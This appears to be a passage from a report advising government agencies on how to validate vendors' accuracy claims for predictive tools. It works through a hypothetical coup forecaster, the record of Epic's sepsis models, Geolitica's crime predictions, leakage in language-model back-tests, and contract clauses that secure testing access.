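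| | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Threshold set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the first threshold, only one in 200 people who fail the test is a spy. The second classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening staff. It said that if an agency used them anyway, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and never be the basis for action against an employee. It added that doctors can use imperfect screening tests because they often have a more accurate follow-up test, which the polygraph lacks. A coup flag is easier to follow up, since the agency can ask its embassy and other sources what is going on.

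### When a 5.4% chance is enough to act on

Whether 5.4% is high enough depends on what the agency would do about it. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this, which Richardson derives in *Predictability and economic value*. Let p be the probability of the event, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avert.

- If the agency acts, it pays C whether or not the event happens.
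- If it does not act, it loses L when the event happens and nothing otherwise, so its average loss is p × L.
- Acting is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when p is greater than C/L.

L should include only the loss that acting would prevent. An evacuation, for example, protects the staff but not the embassy building.

Suppose that three months of extra intelligence collection on one country costs $50,000, and that early knowledge of a coup would save the government $5 million. Both sums, like the tool, are hypothetical. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is 1%, so the agency should act on a flag that indicates a 5.4% chance of a coup. Over a year it would spend about $3.4 million on 67 flags and avert losses of $18 million. Without the tool, the agency would have only the 0.6% chance for each country, which is too low to justify the extra collection.

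Suppose that an evacuation costs $4 million and would avert a loss of $20 million. The cost is 20% of the loss, so evacuating is justified only if the probability of the event is above 20%, and a flag alone doesn't meet that threshold. An agency that evacuated at every flag would spend $269 million a year to avert $72 million of losses.

Officials may reasonably object to putting a price on their colleagues' lives. They can get to the same ratio by asking how many needless evacuations they would accept for each necessary one. If the answer is four, they should act when the probability that an evacuation is needed reaches 20%. Acting on the coup tool's warnings would lead to almost 18 needless evacuations for each necessary one.

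The rule also shows which customers a flag can help. If C/L is above 5.4%, a flag is never enough to act on. If it is below 0.07%, the agency should act even without a flag. The tool is useful only for decisions between these values. Richardson found the same pattern in a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead, which was worthless to users whose C/L was below about 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose their own threshold. An agency should therefore ask for the probabilities, since a vendor that supplies only flags has already chosen a threshold without knowing the customer's costs.

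There are good arguments for setting the threshold either above or below C/L. Setting it at C/L minimises the average loss over many decisions, but a government may worry more about one disastrous year. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, simulated a rare hazard and found that avoiding very large losses required more warnings, and so more false alarms, than minimising the average loss did. According to Roulston and Smith (2004), however, the best threshold can be higher than C/L if false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. For a tool that raises more than one flag a week, ignored warnings are probably the more pressing concern, at least when busy people have to respond to each flag.

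### The claim rewritten

The cost-loss ratio sets the minimum share of flags that must be right, which is 20% for the evacuation. A tool that catches 3.6 attempts a year can therefore raise at most 18 flags a year, of which 14.4 are false alarms. This requires a specificity of at least about 97.7%, well above the 90% in the brochure.

| Element | Agreed wording |
|---|---|
| Event | A coup attempt, as Powell and Thyne define it |
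| Settling source | Their list as it stands 60 days after the quarter ends; a named panel decides disputed cases |
| Area | 160 countries, listed in the contract |
| Time horizon | The calendar quarter that begins the day after the forecast arrives |
| Form | A probability for every country, with a flag above a fixed threshold |
| Decision | Whether to evacuate non-essential embassy staff |
| Baseline | The same number of flags, given to the countries that a public model ranks highest |

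The claim then becomes: "The tool will flag at least 90% of coup attempts, at least 20% of its flags will be right, and it will catch more attempts than the baseline." The claim fails if the tool misses any of these three targets. Four attempts a year are too few to test the claim quickly, which is a problem for the forward test. For the decision about extra collection, the agency could lower the required share of correct flags from 20% to 1% and keep the rest of the claim unchanged.

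Academics already do this much in public. Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (2017) gave the percentage chance of a coup attempt that year for each of 161 countries. Predictive Heuristics published forecasts for 2020, named Powell and Thyne's list as its source on coups, and put its code online. Either method could provide a baseline if somebody reran it with current data. Another candidate is CoupCast, a long-running forecasting project that was preparing a relaunch in 2025. Powell directs CoupCast and also helps decide what goes on the Powell and Thyne list, so an agency that used both would want somebody else to decide the disputed cases.

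### Questions about purpose and scientific basis

A precise claim can still be about the wrong thing or rest on a method that could not work. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies turned to data-mining programs to find terrorists, and in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) a National Research Council committee set out a framework for evaluating them. Much of the report concerns law and privacy, which matter more for a tool that identifies couriers than for one that ranks countries, but its questions about effectiveness apply to both kinds of tool.

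The framework starts with the program's purpose, and asks:

- whether the objective is worthwhile
- whether it is legally appropriate
- whether there is a demand or need for it
- whether something else already achieves it, or could do so more cheaply or less intrusively

A buyer of a coup tool is most likely to skip the last question, which amounts to asking for a baseline. The committee also warned against defining success too narrowly. Grounding every aircraft would be very effective at preventing bombings in flight, but it would also stop millions of innocent people from flying. Similarly, a coup tool that flagged every country would miss no coups, but it would also flag every country where no coup happens.

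The framework's questions about scientific basis are whether the system has a scientific foundation and whether its parts can be expected to work together in the field as well as in a laboratory. The French engineers who counted pixels in Al Jazeera's broadcasts were examining the scientific basis of Montgomery's software. A tool that predicts coups has a plausible foundation up to a point. Powell told VOA that coups are more likely in countries that are poor, face an insurgency or have had a recent coup. These conditions help to rank countries, but most change slowly, so they can't explain how a tool would pick the right three months. A vendor that claims its tool can do this should be able to name the kind of faster-changing signal it uses, such as reported disputes over army promotions, without revealing its code.

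The committee also wanted experimental evidence. It asked whether the system had worked on historical data and under realistic conditions, whether anyone had repeated the successes, and whether critics had tried to defeat it. It said no agency or vendor should do all the testing of a program it promotes. The committee found little evidence of effective evaluation of the programs then used to search databases for terrorist activity.

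### How vague claims escape failure

A vendor can make a failed forecast look correct by changing its date. Suppose a tool flags 67 country-quarters a year at random. It would flag about 10% of coup attempts in the quarter they happen. If a flag also counts when the coup attempt comes up to three quarters later, the figure rises to 36%, and if a flag counts for two years, it rises to 59%, even though the tool is still flagging at random. Rhombus Power's claim about Ukraine is hard to assess partly because its date varied from one telling to the next.

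No outcome can contradict a forecast of "elevated risk". If a country's chance of a coup doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%, its risk is elevated, but it will almost certainly not have a coup. Readers also attach different probabilities to such phrases. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that his colleagues had agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Polygraph screening had the same weakness. The 2003 committee could find no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging answers, so when an employee confessed to something irrelevant, an examiner could count the test as either a success or a failure.

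Vendors also advertise hits without the misses and false alarms. According to BriefGlance, Red Horizon predicted the seizure of a ship off Cuba days before it happened. As with its escalation pathways, that means little without a count of its other predictions and of the seizures it missed. Even the random tool would correctly flag about two coup attempts in five years, and its vendor could truthfully advertise both, with countries and dates. The buyer's best protection is to ask for every forecast the tool made over those five years, including the 330 or so false alarms.

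## Why accuracy figures reported by vendors shrink under independent testing

A vendor can define its terms, disclose its misses and still report higher accuracy than its customers ever get in practice. Measuring that gap requires many independent tests of the same closed tool. Nobody seems to have published such a series of tests for an intelligence tool, and the best documented case comes from hospitals.

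The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the health-records software sold by the American company Epic Systems, estimates which patients will develop sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that affects about one in three people who die in hospital. Like the coup tool, it scores every case, raises an alert above a threshold, and looks for an outcome that most cases never have. But sepsis occurs in roughly 2% to 7% of hospital visits, and the hospital usually learns the outcome within days, so researchers can collect thousands of cases in a year, while coup forecasters need decades to collect that many. The same faults can inflate accuracy figures in both fields, though perhaps by different amounts.

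### The first version of the sepsis model

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet for version 1 of its sepsis prediction tool. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues compared the tool's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

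| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases. It flagged 18% of all patients, and 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Staff would often have learned nothing new from a correct alert, because doctors had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients the model caught, leaving one potentially useful alert for every 38 patients flagged.

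*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reports that Epic disputed the findings. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants alerts for more patients, and that a hospital would tune the model before using it. It added that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom doctors might otherwise have missed, and that customers have "complete transparency" into how it works. The threshold in the study was within Epic's recommended range. The choice of threshold affects the number of alerts, but it can't explain the fall in AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

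Singh attributed the difference to the definition of sepsis. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Epic's statement, as Jercich quotes it, doesn't address the definition.

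### Version 2 and Epic's other models

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Epic's own tests had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the four systems got 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the results were about as good as Epic had reported. Version 1, run in the background on the same patients, scored only 0.65 to 0.84.

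The AUC did not measure most of what a hospital would want to know. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold (out of 100) | Precision | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
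| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss far more than 40% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but only the third-highest precision, because fewer of its patients had sepsis. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of the cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the remainder means catching about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases.

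Even these figures may be slightly generous, because the model was already in use and its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had stayed close to their historical levels, so the effect is probably small.

Epic's products have a mixed record. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 independent studies of more than 2.3 million patients.

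| What the model predicts | AUC that Epic reported | AUC in independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |

The losses run from 0.01 to 0.15, so a standard discount on every vendor's figure would be too harsh on some tools and too lenient on others. A buyer would do better to work out which kinds of inflation could affect a given figure. Not every loss is the vendor's fault, since two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients, who are harder to tell apart than a mixed population.

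### Convenient definitions and units

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested how much the definition of sepsis alone affects the model's measured accuracy. They ran version 2 of the model silently for 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts and compared the same scores with three established definitions.

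| Main use of the definition | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures, but the highest AUC doesn't correspond to the most reliable alerts. At every threshold, alerts were correct more often under the research definition, partly because it includes more than twice as many cases as the hospital quality definition. Lists of coups differ from one another at least as much as these definitions do.

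Measured accuracy also depends on the unit of analysis. The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and researchers usually reduce these to one score per patient. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did this for 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86.

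This method inflates the model's measured accuracy in two ways. It discards any false alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. It also leaves little time for false alarms in patients without sepsis, whose median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%. Many hospitals mute alerts for a while after one goes off, and when the researchers simulated this, the AUC was 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

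The drop is sometimes smaller. Tuttle and colleagues tested the model without retraining it on local records. With retrained versions, the corresponding AUC was 0.84 in the study by Dutta and colleagues, and 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems, where the time limit was 12 hours. A buyer of the coup tool should still ask whether a figure was calculated per country or per quarter, because an embassy has to act on the flag for the current quarter.

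### Unrepresentative samples

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model on data from three health organisations. When other researchers tested it at nine hospitals in a single network, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to Patel and colleagues' figures. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* explains that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. These hospitals also most need sepsis warnings. A coup prediction tool that its vendor developed on West African cases might similarly do badly in Central Asia, and buyers would not learn this from the vendor's brochure.

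Accuracy can also look higher when a sample contains many easy cases. In about two-thirds of the encounters that Dutta and colleagues studied, the patient went home from the emergency department without being admitted, and only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis by the research definition. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis, and the AUC was 0.75. The overall AUC was 0.89, in large part because it included the patients who went home.

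Including stable countries in a test can also inflate a tool's AUC, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a coup prediction tool can only separate 40 fragile countries from 120 stable ones. It scores all 40 above the other 120 but puts the 40 in random order. Suppose too that every coup attempt happens in a fragile country. The tool then scores each attempt above all the stable countries, which supply about three-quarters of the non-events, and on average above half of the remaining quarter. Its AUC is 0.75 + (0.5 × 0.25), or about 0.88. Among the 40 fragile countries, which are the ones of concern, its AUC is 0.5. An agency can detect this by asking for the AUC within that group.

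### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the answers reaches a tool before or during a test. The inputs to version 1 of the sepsis model included treatments such as antibiotics. Doctors often order tests or treatment as soon as they suspect sepsis, before the patient meets the formal criteria, so an order for antibiotics is a strong clue that sepsis is coming. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model's accuracy depended on such clues. They scored it three times on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, each time cutting off the predictions at an earlier point.

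| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before doctors ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the strictest measure, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Some of the drop in accuracy would happen with any model, since there is less information about a patient early in a stay. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had acted before the patient met the criteria, and for many of them an alert would only have reflected what they already suspected.

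Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reported Epic's response that other organisations had studied the same model in different clinical settings and published positive effects on patients. That may well be true, since an alert can speed up treatment even if the doctor already suspected sepsis. But showing that an alert helps patients requires different evidence from showing that it predicts sepsis. Epic seems to have fixed most of the problem in version 2. Wong and colleagues found that its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before any sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

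A political tool could have the same fault. If the coup tool uses foreign ministries' travel warnings as an input, it will do well in a back-test, because diplomats often issue warnings when they hear rumours of a coup. The embassy would then be paying for a forecast based on concerns its own colleagues already had.

Revised data are another source of leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, the American energy company, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer show the original figures, so a back-test of a tool that predicts bankruptcies could use numbers that no investor had at the time. Governments also revise their economic statistics, sometimes years later, so a back-test of a tool that uses them to predict coups should use the version that existed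 on the day of the forecast.

### The best of many private attempts

Suppose a vendor builds ten versions of the coup tool, each of which would catch 60% of coup attempts in the long run, and tests each version on 20 past attempts. The results will vary by chance, and if the versions' errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average catch just over 15 of the 20, or about 76%. The vendor can truthfully publish that result, but the customer will have a tool that catches 60% of attempts in the long run. Real versions of one product tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the gap between the two figures but doesn't remove it.

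*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that scores AI models by users' votes, let a small group of favoured companies test several models in private and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site confirmed that a company could gain an advantage by submitting several entries, even when the underlying models were identical.

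Paleka and colleagues describe another trick, specific to forecasting. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who picked a winner in 2023 and based every answer on that pick had about an even chance of scoring very well, and would otherwise have scored very badly. A vendor with two versions of its tool could have each assume a different winner, then advertise the version that turned out to be right. An independent test of the published version on fresh questions removes the benefit of both kinds of selection.

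### Hits that the seller counts

Geolitica, an American company called PredPol until 2021, sold police departments daily predictions of where and when crimes would occur. Its website quoted a sergeant in Plainfield, New Jersey, who described a restaurant robbery ten feet from a predicted spot and said he loved the department's successes. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the city's police captain did not recognise the incident and doubted that the department had used the software much, if at all.

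Reporters at The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, had found Geolitica's predictions on an unsecured server. They obtained Plainfield's crime reports and patrol records for the same ten months of 2018, which let them check the predictions without seeing any code. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (The Markup, 2023) describes the method. Because a patrol might prevent the predicted crime, the reporters removed the 129 predictions where officers had visited the place. They counted each of the remaining 23,631 as a hit if police recorded a crime of the predicted type, during the predicted shift, inside a box slightly bigger than the one Geolitica had drawn.

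| Type of crime | Predictions | Crimes reported | Crimes that matched a prediction | Share of predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | 336 | 34 | under 0.5% |

Geolitica's precision was below 0.5% partly because it issued about 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded about one crime a day of the predicted types. Even if it had predicted every crime, with one prediction matching each, only 1.4% of its predictions would have been right. Its sensitivity of 10% is a fairer measure, but that is still poor for a product that makes 80 predictions a day. The Markup judged the result slightly better than throwing darts at a map. It couldn't compare the tool with police judgment because it had no list of the places Plainfield's officers would have picked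 themselves. Many crimes also go unreported, so some predictions that looked wrong may have been right.

Those 34 matches work out at about one every nine days, enough for a steady supply of stories like the sergeant's.

The Markup sent its findings and method to Geolitica before publication, but the company, which was about to close, did not respond. SoundThinking, which hired Geolitica's engineers, said it had not bought the crime prediction code. Geolitica had earlier told police in Elgin, Illinois, who had their own doubts, that the software might not work especially well in places with little crime. Plainfield, which had paid $20,500 for its first year, has about half Elgin's population, so Geolitica presumably had reason to suspect that crime there was too low as well.

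### Back-tests of language models

Many newer forecasting tools run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. To back-test one, a developer gives it a past date and asks it to forecast events that have since happened. The developer gets results the same day, but the answers may be in the model's training text or in the web pages its searches return.

Developers usually publish a training cut-off, the date after which nothing should appear in a model's training data. Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are only approximate. When asked about meetings between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October that year answered that it had no knowledge of one. When the researchers told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They add that this might have been a guess, since the press was already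 discussing a visit in October. The safe course is to test a model only on events that happened after its release.

A model's test score can improve even if its training data reveals only part of the answer. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose a forecast made without leaked information gives a coup a 20% chance, and the coup happens. The gap is 0.8, and its square is 0.64. If leaked news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the gap is 0.4 and its square is 0.16, which is a three-quarters reduction in the squared error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives the general rule, on the assumption that leaks pull forecasts towards the truth. A leak that moves the forecast by a share w of the distance to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error.

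Zhang and Stadie also show that the standard check for leakage doesn't work. Testers compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cut-off, and if it does better on the earlier ones, they suspect it has memorised them. But a model's training data is also legitimately more informative about the world near the cut-off than about the world a year later. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cut-offs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which is the pattern testers take for leakage. Adding more questions doesn't help, because scores alone cannot distinguish memorised answers from predictions based on more current information.

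Their remedy is to bring in outside information. One method is to check for a sudden jump in error at the training cut-off, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised answers stop abruptly. Another is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events in question. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models whose scores had looked suspicious, so a back-test of a language model isn't necessarily worthless. But a buyer needs to know which model the tool uses, and a vendor may consider that a secret.

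Searching the web creates a separate leak. Developers try to prevent it by telling the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this with 393 forecasting questions on Google and 389 on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. One question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, with a cut-off in November 2021. Google returned a missile database from 2017 whose owners had kept updating it through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a link beside the text to news of a launch in December 2023.

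El Lahib and colleagues then gave a language model different sets of these pages for 93 questions where the answer had leaked. With clean pages, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24, about what it would get by answering 50% every time. With pages containing strong leaks, it scored 0.11. Those 93 questions were the worst affected, so the average inflation across a whole back-test would be smaller.

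Some developers check for leaked information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, describes an automated detector for leaked search results. Removing every question the detector flagged changed the system's Brier score by no more than 0.001. This is somewhat reassuring, but in one evaluation the detector caught 16 leaks and missed 9.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a tester in 2025 running a back-test with the question of whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can already know the answer only if it is no. In one published set of questions, at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons. Questions that developers write afterwards from news reports are worse, because the news mostly covers things that happened. Nobody in early 2023 would have thought to ask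 whether the presidential guard in Niger would detain the president that July, so such a specific question suggests that the answer is yes. In one set of questions written this way, simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

A tool may also match human forecasters by copying their estimates. Many test questions come from public websites where people post their own forecasts, which an agency can read for free.

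### Questions to ask about a reported figure

A vendor can answer all of these questions without revealing its code. A forward test avoids most of the problems behind these questions, but it takes time, and the answers help an agency decide whether to run one.

- How did you define the event, and what is the figure under the definition we intend to use?
- Does the figure count countries, quarters or individual alerts?
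- Which cases did you leave out, and how many real events were among them?
- How well does the tool do among the cases that are hard to call, such as the 40 most fragile countries?
- When did each input become available, and do any of the inputs record that somebody already suspected the event?
- How many versions of the tool did you try, on how many sets of past events, and what did the others score?
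- Who decided which forecasts were hits, and can we have the full list of forecasts?
- If the tool uses a language model, which one, when did its developer release it, and could it search the live web during the test?
- Has anybody with no stake in the result tested the version you are selling, and on whose data?

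## What access to demand, and how to secure it in the contract

An agency needs access to check a vendor's answers to those questions, but US agencies have often bought tools without it. In their 2024 inventories, they listed 1,757 AI systems and judged 227 of them likely to affect people's rights or safety, according to Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems*. Vendors alone had built more than half of the 227. For at least 25, the agencies reported no documentation of the training and evaluation data. For at least 105, they had no access to the source code, and for another 60 they left that question blank. The Veterans Health Administration, which was acquiring an algorithm to predict chronic disease, could not tell how the company had obtained the veterans' medical records it used for training.

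Military and intelligence agencies, the most likely buyers of a coup tool, did not have to publish inventories. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon itself can get the data it needs to check proprietary systems, though they don't claim to have shown that it can't. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the military's inventories are secret.

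### Five levels of access

Vendor documents, such as brochures, data sheets and reports of past tests, are the easiest thing to get. They show what the vendor claims, how it defines the event it predicts and which cases it left out. Vendors told the government that a "model scorecard", which describes the data and methods without revealing trade secrets, should usually be enough. Cari Miller, who co-founded the nonprofit AI Procurement Lab, told Gizmodo that scorecards were "not a bad starting point, but only a starting point".

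In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald of CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a more demanding document, a standard "system card" for AI that intelligence agencies buy from outside suppliers. It covers legal questions, the supply chain, performance, security and ethics. The supply-chain section for a coup-forecasting tool should show, for example, whether the tool runs on another company's language model. Standard headings also make it easier to compare rival products and notice what a supplier has left blank. But much of the information still comes from the supplier. Epic's technical information sheet for its sepsis model reported a far higher AUC than the Michigan researchers found.

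Black-box access means permission to send inputs and read outputs without seeing the internals. It lets an agency measure accuracy on cases it chose and change one input at a time to see how the output responds. If testers add a report that troops have surrounded the presidential palace and the coup tool's probability doesn't move, they learn, without seeing any code, that the tool doesn't respond to an obvious warning sign. Many tools now on sale don't allow this kind of testing because subscribers can only read scores on a screen. Their buyers have to ask for a test copy with a news feed they can edit.

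Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than black-box access. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they tend to miss rare failures and have little to explain the ones they find. Auditors who can see the internals can search for failures much more efficiently, and those who can read the development records know where to look. The argument is strongest for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, which accept almost any text. The coup tool makes only 640 forecasts a year, and an agency can check all of them against events, so the argument applies to it mainly for conditions that have not yet occurred, such as a hostile government planting false reports in the news feed.

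Full logs of past outputs are probably the best value for a buyer who mostly wants to measure accuracy. A useful log contains every forecast the tool issued, flagged or not, with the time of issue and the software version. Five years of the coup tool's forecasts would fill 3,200 spreadsheet rows and cover about 20 coup attempts, so the agency could calculate sensitivity, precision and calibration within days. The results would be rough, since a tool that caught 18 of the 20 attempts could have a long-run sensitivity anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The versions that produced the log may differ from the one on sale. The vendor could also have edited the log, so the agency should compare a sample of rows with the copies that earlier customers received at the time.

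An agency that knows a tool's data sources and training cut-off can tell which past events make a fair test. It can check whether the tool uses travel warnings as input, and whether its language model might have read about the coups in the back-test. Knowing the sources can also keep an official from treating two tools' warnings of a coup in Chad as independent when both vendors rely on the same local newspaper. But a list of sources doesn't show how much weight the tool gives each one, or whether its forecasts are any good.

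Code and weights (the numbers a model learned in training) are the hardest to get. An agency that has both, along with the other software the tool depends on, can run the tool on its own computers, feed it classified reports and keep an unchanged copy. It can also check whether the software does what the vendor describes. New York City's medical examiner once used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, to analyse mixed DNA samples. After a federal judge gave the defence access to the code in 2016, Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, found a function that dropped some data from the calculation and that the laboratory's published method did not disclose. The laboratory defended its results.

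An agency can't work out, even from the complete code, how many of next year's coup attempts the tool will catch. If it has to choose, it should therefore take the prediction log and a right to run tests rather than the code, at least for a tool that ranks countries. The case for demanding the code is much stronger for a tool that identifies couriers, because the agency seldom learns whether the tool was right, and the people accused may be entitled to an explanation.

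### How much a test takes on trust

Two agencies can both say they "independently evaluated" a tool even if one only read the vendor's test report and the other ran its own tests for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that would show the difference, designed for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly draw conclusions about one particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2 requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out deception serious enough to matter, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

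The scale grades how much confidence an audit supports, which depends on more than access. Suppose an agency tests the coup tool against a log that the vendor compiled. Even if the agency's calculations are correct, a dishonest vendor could have deleted the quarters in which the tool did worst. If the log comes from an earlier customer's files instead, the result no longer depends on the vendor's honesty. An official who receives the result ought to know where the log came from.

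Brundage and colleagues also want governments to write audit requirements into procurement, with the strongest ones for areas such as health and defence. Legislators are starting to require audits too, but their laws will not cover most sellers of political forecasts. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require independent audits from 2028, but only of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governments can't rely on voluntary access either, because a company can withhold it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest Claude model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A government that buys from a small forecasting company can usually get access only through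 the contract.

### Clauses to obtain before award

The buyer has the most leverage before it awards the contract, while bidders are still competing. A year later, analysts have built the tool into their work and switching is expensive, so the vendor has little reason to grant new rights. Six terms matter most for validation.

The testing clause should specify how long the agency has, how many queries it may run and who pays for them. It should also let the agency bring in outside testers and interview the vendor's engineers without a manager in the room, because staff often know about faults that never appear in documents. The KGB's officers in London did not believe their own alarming reports, and much of the evidence about Rhombus Power's failures came from former employees.

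The contract should let the agency share validation results with other agencies, allied governments and legislative committees. The clause should name each of these groups, since a general permission to share "internally" may not cover them. A right to share results with other agencies would have helped the Air Force, which awarded a contract involving Dennis Montgomery's technology years after the CIA had dropped his material.

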